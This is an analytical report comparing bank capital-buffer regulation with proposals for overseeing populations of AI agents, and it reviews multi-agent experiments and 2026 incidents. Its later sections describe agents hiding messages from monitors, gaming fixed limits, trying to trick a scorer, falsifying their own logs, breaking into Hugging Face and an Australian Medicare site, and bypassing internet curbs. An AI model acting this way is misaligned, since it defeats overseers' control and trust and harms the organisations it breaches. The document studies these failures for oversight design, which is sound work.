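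The delay is even longer when measured from the data. Denar.mk's *Одлука на Народната банка*, a news report from North Macedonia, describes the central bank's decision to keep its rate at 2% for the first quarter of 2028. The bank assessed risks with figures up to the third quarter of 2026, which will be at least fifteen months old by the start of 2028. Many share-price booms would be more than half over in that time.

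The Lithuanian and Croatian increases are each a quarter of a percentage point. For a bank with risk-weighted assets of €10 billion, that is €25 million of capital. An authority that already has a buffer in place can raise it in small steps, and being a year late with one step does much less harm than being a year late with the whole buffer.

Attention has meanwhile moved to when authorities should release buffers. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, addressed this in a Frankfurt speech on 2 December 2026, published by the ECB as *Effective macroprudential policy in an uncertain world* (2026). In *欧央行副行长称经济下行不应自动释放银行缓冲* (2026), the Chinese financial news service 中财网 reported his main point as a change from the ECB's earlier thinking. He said that a downturn in the financial cycle does not automatically mean that authorities should release their buffers. If the risk to the system is still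 high, they should keep them for later use. He thought that risk in the euro area was high because of expensive financial assets, rising public debt and geopolitical tension.

Under the older approach, the buffer rose and fell with the cycle. Vujčić's version separates the state of the cycle from the need for relief. Lowering capital requirements can help when lending falls because banks are short of capital, but it will hardly raise lending when firms do not want to borrow. Most authorities surveyed for the ECB/ESRB report had made a similar distinction. They would lower the buffer rate towards its neutral level as a boom faded, but would go below that level only if banks were sharply restricting credit or borrowers were starting to default.

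The difference in notice periods supports Vujčić. If capital is not constraining lending, an authority loses little by waiting three months to release a buffer, and it can still act in a day if that changes. Restoring a buffer released too early takes at least a year and, judging by the British record, often much longer. The ECB's November 2026 financial stability review also recommended keeping buffers in place because requirements were not restraining lending and widespread losses had not appeared, EconoTimes reported.

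Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, told the European Parliament that a disruption to oil prices or supplies can take about a year to show up in banks' balance sheets, according to *ΕΚΤ*, a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. If banks expect those losses and cut lending straight away, an authority that waits for defaults will be up to a year late. Surveys of bank lending give earlier evidence. Buch said the ECB's own survey pointed to higher risk and weak demand for loans, rather than capital requirements, as the main influences on lending. But banks that restrict loans because they see more risk may also be protecting their capital, so the survey cannot cleanly separate the two causes.

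Vujčić's condition is also easy to satisfy. Officials can nearly always name some serious threat to the financial system, and those who release a buffer just before a second shock can expect to be blamed. An authority that keeps its buffer for as long as risk seems high may never release it. Banks that expect this will treat the buffer as a permanent requirement and cut lending to stay above it, which is what a releasable buffer was supposed to prevent. The ECB cannot settle this itself, because national authorities decide when to release. Those authorities could publish what evidence of restricted lending would lead them to release the buffer, and their intentions would be more believable if they did so while it is full and nobody is asking for relief.

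## Proposals and arguments about overseeing populations of AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks and deal with other programs with little human help. Researchers have begun to design oversight for large populations of agents that belong to different owners and react to one another. If the owners cooperated, an overseer could have better records than a bank regulator and act faster. It might be able to act within seconds, whereas a bank regulator who recognises a boom may have to wait another year for a higher capital buffer to take effect. But the overseer would have few past crises to learn from, and companies might replace the agents before it could use what it had learned about them.

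### Three versions of the overseer

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) worry about abilities that a group of agents has but none of its members has alone. For example, one agent asks a second to find a company's accounts, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. Together they produce a financial report that none of them could have written alone. Tomašev and colleagues think human-level general ability could first appear in such a group, and that people might not notice at once.

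One proposal would have agents deal with one another inside a controlled market, with checks on their access to the internet, the financial system and vital infrastructure. Each agent, and any agent it helped create, would have an unforgeable identity linked to its legal owner. A tamper-proof log would record each agent's actions and the main factors in its decisions. An overseer would monitor the whole network of transactions for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in volume or a group of agents taking over much of the computing power. It could respond at first by charging some agents more or limiting their speed, and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity.

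Some of the charges follow the same reasoning as capital buffers, although Tomašev and colleagues do not make that comparison. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes other agents' searches less accurate and more expensive, so it would pay a fee that rises the more its text resembles what the database already holds. Someone would have to estimate the harm in advance, as with banks' forced sales, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that current methods may not be able to do this for a complicated chain of actions.

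Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose four layers of oversight for AI in finance. A module beside each AI model checks its behaviour and can intervene within milliseconds. The firm combines the data from all its models, regulators run their own AI agents to compare firms, and independent auditors provide a further check. The higher layers are meant to catch harm that the lower ones miss. In spoofing, for instance, a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders it intends to cancel. If ten agents each place a few such orders, each agent may look innocent, but the firm's combined records show the pattern.

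The regulator in this scheme would see much less than the overseer in *Distributional AGI Safety*, because firms would keep the detailed records and pass on only anonymised, aggregated data. Kurshan and colleagues claim that this closes the information gap between microprudential oversight and macroprudential stability. That is doubtful, because Hayek's complaint about totals seems to apply. Suppose the agents at each of three firms hold $10 billion of the same bonds. The total of $30 billion does not show whether the agents all run on the same model and would sell on the same signal. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) proposes having firms report which models and suppliers they use, and watching for firms whose risks move together. That would help in this example.

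The claim about regulators is also the least tested part of the scheme. For their case study of spoofing, Kurshan and colleagues fit earlier simulations into their framework. The simulations support putting controls beside each model, but they do not test the regulator's layer or all four layers together.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys what can go wrong when agents interact and lists possible remedies. Regulators could require pauses, make agents return to earlier strategies, control when their models are updated or limit how many can interact. Of the writers discussed in this section, Hammond and colleagues assume the least about what an overseer can see. They say someone would first have to collect basic facts, such as how often agents deal with each other instead of with people, which agents form clusters and which are central. They expect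 private companies to build some of the necessary tools, especially those that make agents more useful, but to invest too little in reporting incidents.

### Where AI helps a supervisor least

An overseer of thousands of fast agents would need AI to read the records. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) conclude in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that AI suits microprudential supervision much better than macroprudential supervision. Their ratings of some tasks show why.

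| Task | Data | Changes to the rules | Objectives | Harm from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and compliance | Ample | Very few | Clear | Small |
| Microprudential risk management | Ample | Very few | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank, or severe market turmoil | Rare | Anything may change | Complex | Severe |
| Global systemic crisis | Very rare or none | Anything may change | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

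Fraud is common and the rules against it rarely change between decisions, whereas a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in its details. Regulators learned only after the 2008 crisis that they should have been watching which parts of complex mortgage securities the banks had kept. Data from ordinary days are also a poor guide to how banks behave under stress, because a bank that seeks profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 will seek only to survive on the remaining one.

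Even the objective may change in a severe crisis, because politicians take charge and sometimes rewrite the law in an emergency session. Nobody can therefore tell an AI system in advance exactly what to aim for. Danielsson calls this "wrong way risk", meaning that an AI system has the least information to work with when people need it most.

The argument fits the forecasting evidence, since the machine-learning methods that Beutel and colleagues tested did worse than a simpler model when they had few crises to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann allow an exception. If past data include trials of a policy, AI may be able to learn how people respond to it, which partly answers the Lucas critique, but it cannot learn this about an untried policy. They also warn that a supervisor who buys AI from the same supplier as the firms may share their blind spots, and advise authorities to use several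 systems.

Danielsson and Uthemann's distinction between types of financial regulation probably also applies to overseeing AI agents. Catching an agent that uses data without permission resembles fraud detection, which has clear rules and many cases. Judging whether a whole population of agents is close to a damaging chain reaction resembles macroprudential work. Success at catching rule-breakers would therefore be weak evidence that an overseer could foresee a chain reaction. People may treat it as strong evidence because they tend to trust AI after it does simple tasks well, and then give it harder ones.

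### Better records, if their owners share them

None of these works compares AI agents with the countercyclical buffer. The comparison in the table is inferred from the Basel Committee's arrangements and the proposals' assumptions about agents.

| | Countercyclical buffer | Population of AI agents | Source for the column on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer sees | Mostly quarterly statistics | A log of every action, if owners keep and share it | Tomašev and colleagues |
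| Time to impose a restriction | Up to a year | Milliseconds for a control beside the model | Kurshan and colleagues |
| Time to lift a mistaken restriction | None, but restoring it takes up to a year | Short, if someone has built a safe way to restart | Tomašev and colleagues |

Logs would remove the part of the recognition delay that comes from slow statistics. They would also weaken the objection that nobody observes the true value of an asset. Suppose transactions between agents triple in a week. The total doesn't show whether the cause is a popular new shopping service or a group of agents caught in a loop, but the overseer could check the log to see what the agents were buying. Officials judging house prices cannot look up future rents.

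Access to the logs is the weak point, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that central oversight may not be possible. Hammond and colleagues note that developers may need to test their agents together, since the agents will interact once deployed, but that commercial secrecy may prevent this. The people and computers involved are also spread across countries with different laws. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to run, an overseer may find it hard to restrain the agents others build on it. An overseer with perfect logs for 90% of agents could still miss a chain reaction that began among the other 10%.

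An overseer could also have every message and still miss what some of them mean. Hammond and colleagues report that language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so two agents could reach an agreement in messages the overseer reads without noticing it. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore also look for agents whose behaviour moves together. Agents that run on the same model may behave this way without any agreement. Whether they agreed matters for assigning blame, but hardly at all for the stability of the system, because simultaneous sales lower prices just as much either way.

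### A short record that researchers can rerun

Lack of history is probably a worse problem for an overseer of AI agents than for a bank regulator. No list of failures in populations of advanced AI agents compares with the 50 banking crises that Greenwood and colleagues studied. A list based on one generation of models may also be a poor guide to the next, because a company can replace the model behind all its agents overnight, whereas credit statistics measure roughly the same thing for decades.

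Researchers can run a population of agents many times, which they cannot do with a country. Suppose a chain reaction occurs in 1% of runs. A thousand runs would produce about ten chain reactions, enough to estimate the risk at roughly 0.4 to 1.6%. A country with one crisis every 43 years would take 430 years to have ten. Researchers could also change one rule and repeat the runs. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that financial authorities could similarly use AI models as artificial laboratories for trying out policies.

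This precision is of little use if the simulated agents behave differently from the real ones. Hammond and colleagues point out that simulating a large population of the most advanced agents would cost too much, so researchers may have to train smaller models to imitate them in a narrow setting. They also cite research on simple learning programs whose behaviour typically becomes chaotic as the number of agents grows, so that tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. An overseer might learn how often such a population fails, and that would be enough to justify a permanent safeguard. Timing a temporary one would require predicting the next failure, which the overseer might be unable to do.

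Danielsson suggests that a regulator's AI could connect directly to private firms' AI systems and ask how they would respond to a shock, possibly without seeing the firms' data. He does not set out a procedure, but the regulator might, for example, ask the agents of five firms what they would do if prices fell by 5%. Suppose each replies that it would sell $2 billion of securities. If those sales would lower prices by another three percentage points, the regulator asks again about a fall of 8%, and continues until the answers stop changing or the sales grow out of control.

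Such an exercise would measure some of the endogenous risk that bank regulators struggle to see before a crisis. It would fail if the agents behaved differently in a real fall in prices than in the test, or if the firms updated them soon after the test. The regulator would still need to estimate how far each round of sales would lower prices.

### Limits that agents learn to avoid

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to stay just below fixed limits, and cite Goodhart's law. If an overseer pauses any agent that makes more than 1,000 transactions a minute, an agent may learn to stop at 990, or its owner may divide the work among ten agents. Banks also adapt to rules, for example by moving loans to an investment fund, but agents could probably change their behaviour much faster.

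Danielsson and Uthemann give an early example of a program exploiting gaps in rules that its opponents thought were complete. In the 1980s, a program called EURISKO beat all its human competitors in a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships, which kept the rest of its fleet manoeuvrable. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three victories, and eventually told its creator, Douglas Lenat, that he and his program were no longer welcome. An overseer could not easily exclude AI agents that businesses depend on.

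Tomašev and colleagues would keep the triggers for intervention secret and vary them. Danielsson recommends almost the opposite for central bank support in a market crash. He thinks some triggers should be public and automatic, although central banks prefer to leave unclear when they will step in. If a central bank has publicly committed to intervene once prices have fallen by, say, 10%, trading programs gain nothing from a joint strategy that is profitable only after a larger fall.

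The two recommendations are compatible, because an overseer can hide how it detects misconduct and still announce what it will do to stop a collapse. Kydland and Prescott's argument favours announcing the response, provided people believe officials will carry it out. But if the trigger is hidden, outsiders cannot tell whether the overseer ignored it under pressure. An overseer could provide some of the openness Keller wanted by publishing old triggers after replacing them.

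Monitoring may reduce the harm agents do even if they adapt to it and are never caught. In simulations that Hammond and colleagues cite, a spoofing program altered its orders to escape better and better detectors, but this made it less effective at misleading other traders. Kurshan and colleagues describe a program that eventually had to trade honestly to avoid detection. These results concern one known form of manipulation, though, and a detector trained on it may miss a new one.

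### Stopping agents in time

Faster controls help only if they are fast compared with the agents. Suppose a harmful instruction passes from agent to agent, and the number affected doubles every ten seconds. It would reach about 1,000 agents in 100 seconds and a million in 200. An automatic pause after one minute would come when only 64 were affected, but a committee that met after five minutes would be too late. Danielsson expects AI to shorten financial crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, which leaves little time for the discussion that precedes a change in a capital buffer.

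Some automatic pauses will be false alarms, but these could do little harm. A monitor that checks once a minute makes about 525,600 checks a year. If one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, there will be about 53 needless pauses a year. At two minutes each, they would stop activity for less than two hours. By contrast, banks may have to hold extra capital for a year or more after a false alarm about credit. An overseer of agents could therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than a bank regulator, as long as pausing and restarting the agents does little harm.

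Exchanges already use pauses of this kind. They temporarily halted trading during the American flash crash of May 2010, when the stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that such a simple switch would work for AI strategies that span several markets. A pause could stop an agent after it had sold shares in one market but before it had used the money to repay a loan in another. Danielsson adds that firms may come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off causes more disruption than leaving it on, and that the AI may anticipate attempts to shut it down.

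Stopping an agent does not stop other agents to which it has delegated work, so Tomašev and colleagues want the overseer to track every task that agents delegate. Hammond and colleagues also propose tools for undoing agents' actions. Without such tools, a pause prevents further harm but leaves earlier payments, messages and deletions in place.

An automatic pause does not need a vote during a boom, which limits inaction bias. But people still have to choose the threshold, and owners who would lose business during a pause have reason to lobby for a high one. Competition may add to the pressure. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, reckless agents will have an advantage over careful ones. They hope customers will pay more for certified agents, but customers would have to be able to tell the difference.

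They also recognise that powerful people or a group of agents could take control of a central overseer. Kurshan and colleagues would spread oversight among several independent bodies, mainly so that an attack on one does not disable the rest. Agur and Sharma's worry about lobbying when agencies share decisions probably applies here. Several bodies could share the monitoring while one kept the power to order a pause. That would make responsibility clearer, but it would also give lobbyists or attackers a single body to focus on.

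### A threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. This threshold is open to the objection that fixed rules are too crude, but it is much easier to agree on than a judgement about risk, so it leaves less room for delay.

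However, it measures the computing used in training and not what the model can do. Suppose, for illustration, that developers need only a third as many operations each year to reach the same capability. After t years, a capability that once took 10²⁵ operations takes

10²⁵ / 3ᵗ.

That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. The later models are just as capable but fall below the threshold. To keep covering them, officials would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, and they would need to know how quickly efficiency was improving.

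The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold and classify models below it as posing systemic risk, so in practice it is closer to the Basel Committee's guided discretion than to a fixed rule. This discretion makes the rule less crude, but it depends on officials noticing that the threshold has become outdated and acting before many capable models have passed below it.

Even if lowered, the threshold would still apply to one model at a time and give the same result whether a company runs one copy or a million. If 10,000 agents ran on models trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations each, none of the models would cross the current threshold, whatever the agents did to one another. The threshold resembles a capital requirement based only on the risks of a single bank. Hammond and colleagues recommend documenting which products depend on which models and data. With such records, an overseer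 could at least estimate how many agents would fail together if a model they shared had a fault.

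## Experiments and incidents with many AI agents

A few experiments and accidents provide the evidence on whether anyone could oversee a large population of AI agents. In one experiment, a single stubborn agent among 48 overturned a shared habit, but with a different model it took two-thirds of the agents. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to link its own agents to an attack that about 700 of them had joined. It had logs of what the agents did, and its security tools had raised alarms beforehand, but its staff did not understand what the data meant. Bank regulators, by contrast, often wait months for data.

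### A tipping point that depends on the model

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had AI language models play a coordination game. Two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Agents remembered only their last five meetings and did not know they belonged to a group. The populations still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

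Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of first meetings, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third meeting, the share was 56%. The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. Agents that failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. M then won more meetings, which led more agents to choose it.

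An observer who tested agents individually, before any meetings, would have found no bias. Testing one agent with every possible memory would reveal it, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of letters grows. With two letters, a meeting has four possible outcomes, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible memories of five meetings. With ten letters, there are 100 outcomes per meeting and ten billion possible memories.

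Ashery and colleagues then let populations settle on one letter and introduced committed agents that always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% of the population, or one agent in 48, to 67%. The letter that populations tended to settle on by themselves was harder to replace. With Llama 3.1, populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. An earlier experiment with people had put the threshold at 25%, which would have been badly wrong for several of these populations.

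Even the rate of failed meetings would have misled an observer. If one agent in 48 always plays the new letter and the rest keep to the old one, about 4% of meetings fail. If six agents in 24 always play the new letter, 39% fail. Yet the first population could be about to switch, while the second, running on the model with the 67% threshold, was in no danger of switching. An alarm set at a 20% failure rate would have missed the first case and raised a false alarm in the second.

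The thresholds vary partly because the tests differed. The 2% figure comes from larger populations whose agents remembered three meetings instead of five, and a shorter memory probably makes an old habit easier to overturn. For the other models, a switch counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so the test would have missed a slower one. All the agents in a population ran on the same model and met at random, which is unlikely among agents with different owners. The newest of the four models dates from 2024.

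Critics objected that the models might be reproducing accounts of such experiments in their training data, and that it is trivial for an agent to repeat a letter that has just worked. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answered that these objections overlook the biases that appeared only in groups and the small minorities that overturned conventions. The reply convincingly answers the charge of triviality. But if training data did shape the results, agents might behave differently in situations nobody has written about.

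An overseer could therefore have learned the tipping point in advance only by running trials with the same model and the same pair of letters, and would have had to repeat the trials whenever an owner changed the model. The experiment measured how many committed agents it took to cause a switch, but did not test whether a monitor who saw only the early rounds could have warned of one in time.

### Alarms before the attack on Hugging Face

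The July incident began in a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. OpenAI published this account in a technical report the following month.

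| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another in a shared software store |
| About 26 May | An internal team notices some of the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the store. Staff find that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down |
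| 7 July | The tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to further unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and stops the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the link public |

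The recognition delay is nine days from the start of the attack, 23 days from the June alert and 55 days from the first sighting in May. Slow data explain little of this delay, because staff already knew on 27 June that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not appreciate the importance of the messages. Hayek's complaint about dispersed knowledge, which usually concerns a whole economy, also applies here because the relevant facts were scattered among teams in one company.

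OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. These signals may seem more informative in hindsight than they were at the time, as in the forecasting tests for banking crises. Judging the decision of 27 June fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts were false alarms. But a high rate of false alarms would not necessarily excuse the decision. If only one such alert in 100 preceded an attack, stopping the test each time would still be worthwhile if an attack did more than 99 times the harm of a needless stop. Delaying a test for a day does very little harm compared with breaking into another company's systems.

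OpenAI brought in three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message. By the afternoon of 11 July, nearly all the agents using the board were taking part in the attack.

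Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for a way to trick the program that scored them. They quickly worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also read their records to see how they had got them, so they kept looking for a way round this check. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had adapted to a rule they expected, as the Lucas critique would predict, although as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not implemented the check.

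One agent had unusual influence. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments that agents gave one another, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. A monitor that tracked which agents were giving orders might have identified it. Removing it might not have stopped the attack, though, because other agents were already pursuing the same projects and might have taken its place.

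The investigation also weakens the assumption that an overseer would have reliable logs. Agents researched how to alter their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed contained some successful falsification, all of it small. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were also so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

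Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period they could examine. Their remit excluded the events of May and OpenAI's own response, so the part of the chronology that matters most for recognition delay relies on OpenAI's account. METR, the research organisation that employs Wijk and Cotra, took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the work. The investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that worry about discouraging future cooperation affected some of their judgements while drafting. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing this pressure. Bank supervisors who need access to the firms they oversee face a similar one.

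METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Agents can do damage in hours, but finding out why may take about as long as waiting for the next quarter's credit figures.

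### Eighty-four days in Australia

A second OpenAI incident involved a single agent, so it is evidence about detection and disclosure but not about how populations of agents behave. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. After a website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, refused it some of the data, the agent broke into the site and opened files that were not public. The government believes the agent saw no personal information, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

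TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the dates of the breach, its discovery and OpenAI's warning to the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents tabled in the Australian parliament that cover what happened next. Some dates differ by a day between American and Australian time.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
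| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery of it | 18 June – 11 August | 54 |
| From the discovery to an email to the government | 11 August – 10 September | 30 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 – 19 September | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 19 – 24 September | 5 |

A lack of information explains only the first 54 of these 98 days. OpenAI then waited a month to report what it had found, and emailed the report to a mailbox meant for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency read the email for almost 36 hours. Staff then spent several more days confirming the weakness before senior officials heard of it. Some checking was reasonable, but the episode suggests that an overseer needs an agreed channel for warnings as well as good detectors.

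OpenAI found the breach because it searched billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Without the first incident, it might have found the second much later or never. The company has since started monitoring its agents in real time during tests. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that this had allowed it to report another improper access to the state government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That is far shorter than 84 days, but if the 48 hours ran from the discovery rather than the access itself, the fair comparison is with the 30 days OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach.

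Delays in disclosed incidents also make detection look faster than it is, because incidents that nobody has found are missing from the record. Suppose five breaches occur and the company finds two of them, after 9 and 54 days. The average delay for the known cases is about 32 days, but the median for all five is longer than 54 days because the company has not found the other three. Both incidents here come from one company and happened in tests or training without the full protections that its customers' agents have. They show that long delays can occur at a well-funded developer, but not how common such delays are or how well other developers do. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, told the same committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar cases on Australian sites, but this is also a developer's report on itself.

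### A revised measure of capability

An overseer might hope to get earlier warning by measuring how capable the models are before anyone deploys them. METR publishes one of the best-known measures, the time horizon. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

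p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where h is the time horizon and β determines how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1 has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task. If β is 0.5, tasks must be as short as 45 minutes for the same chance.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted this curve. The old method penalised high values of β, which made the curves too flat and exaggerated the strongest models' horizons. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

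Other choices affect the estimates more than the mistake did. The corrected horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model with the highest score at the time, was about 12 hours. It fell to just over seven hours if METR left out the publicly available tasks. It fell to nine hours if METR counted all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. This change could only improve the model's record, but it lowered the horizon because the curve no longer had to be flat enough to account for failures on easy tasks. METR thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

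Like the credit-to-GDP gap, the time horizon is least reliable for the most recent cases, where officials would most want to use it. The time horizon has this problem because few tasks are long enough to test the limits of the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

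But the March revision would rarely have changed a decision. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons grew about sixfold over nine months. At that pace, if a model's time horizon were overstated by 20%, newer models would reach the overstated figure in about five weeks. If it were overstated by a factor of two, they would take about three and a half months, which is still much shorter than the four years between the US credit gap's warning in 2003 and the crisis.

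The time horizon also measures what one model can do, not systemic risk. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in July reached some goals together that they could not have reached alone. A perfectly accurate horizon for the model they ran on would not have shown how many of them would join an attack, because that depended on a shared software store, a batch of impossible tasks and the messages they sent one another.

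### Pauses after the event

Developers decide for themselves whether a warning justifies stopping work, and they face commercial pressure to continue. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A pause is therefore least likely when the race between developers is closest, which may also be when they take the greatest risks.

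There is a respectable argument for the change. Suppose a developer that pauses avoids an expected loss of 5, but loses 10 if its rivals carry on and only 2 if they pause too. A promise to pause alone would not be believable, but an agreement among all the developers would benefit each of them. In September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord relies on the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so a company that fears losing 10 can still carry on.

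Yet developers did pause, sometimes delaying important work. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. In August it suspended one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations during tests, halted outside hacking tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access. The company then paused most work in which its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

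These pauses are good evidence that competition does not make restraint impossible. They are much weaker evidence that developers will act on a warning, because all of them came after something had gone wrong, as did the release of capital buffers in March 2020. OpenAI's decisions before the attack are a better test of inaction bias. It let the test continue on 27 June, and it resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over the software store. Staff may have misjudged the danger, though, and one case is not enough to tell a mistake from a reluctance to interrupt useful work, nor is the Federal Reserve's long run of zero buffer settings.

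Australia is moving to take some of these decisions away from developers. In November 2026 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents rapidly. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations ask officials to consider reporting deadlines but do not set one. The government expects to legislate in 2027. Until then, disclosure remains up to the companies, although OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta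 OpenAI*.

A reporting deadline would have shortened the 30 days that OpenAI took to warn the government, but not the 54 days before it noticed the breach. It could even delay detection, because a company that must report whatever it finds has less reason to look. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) describes the parliamentary committee's proposal, which addresses this more directly by placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings. The experts would still have to recognise which of many alerts mattered, and someone would need the power to stop a test on their advice.
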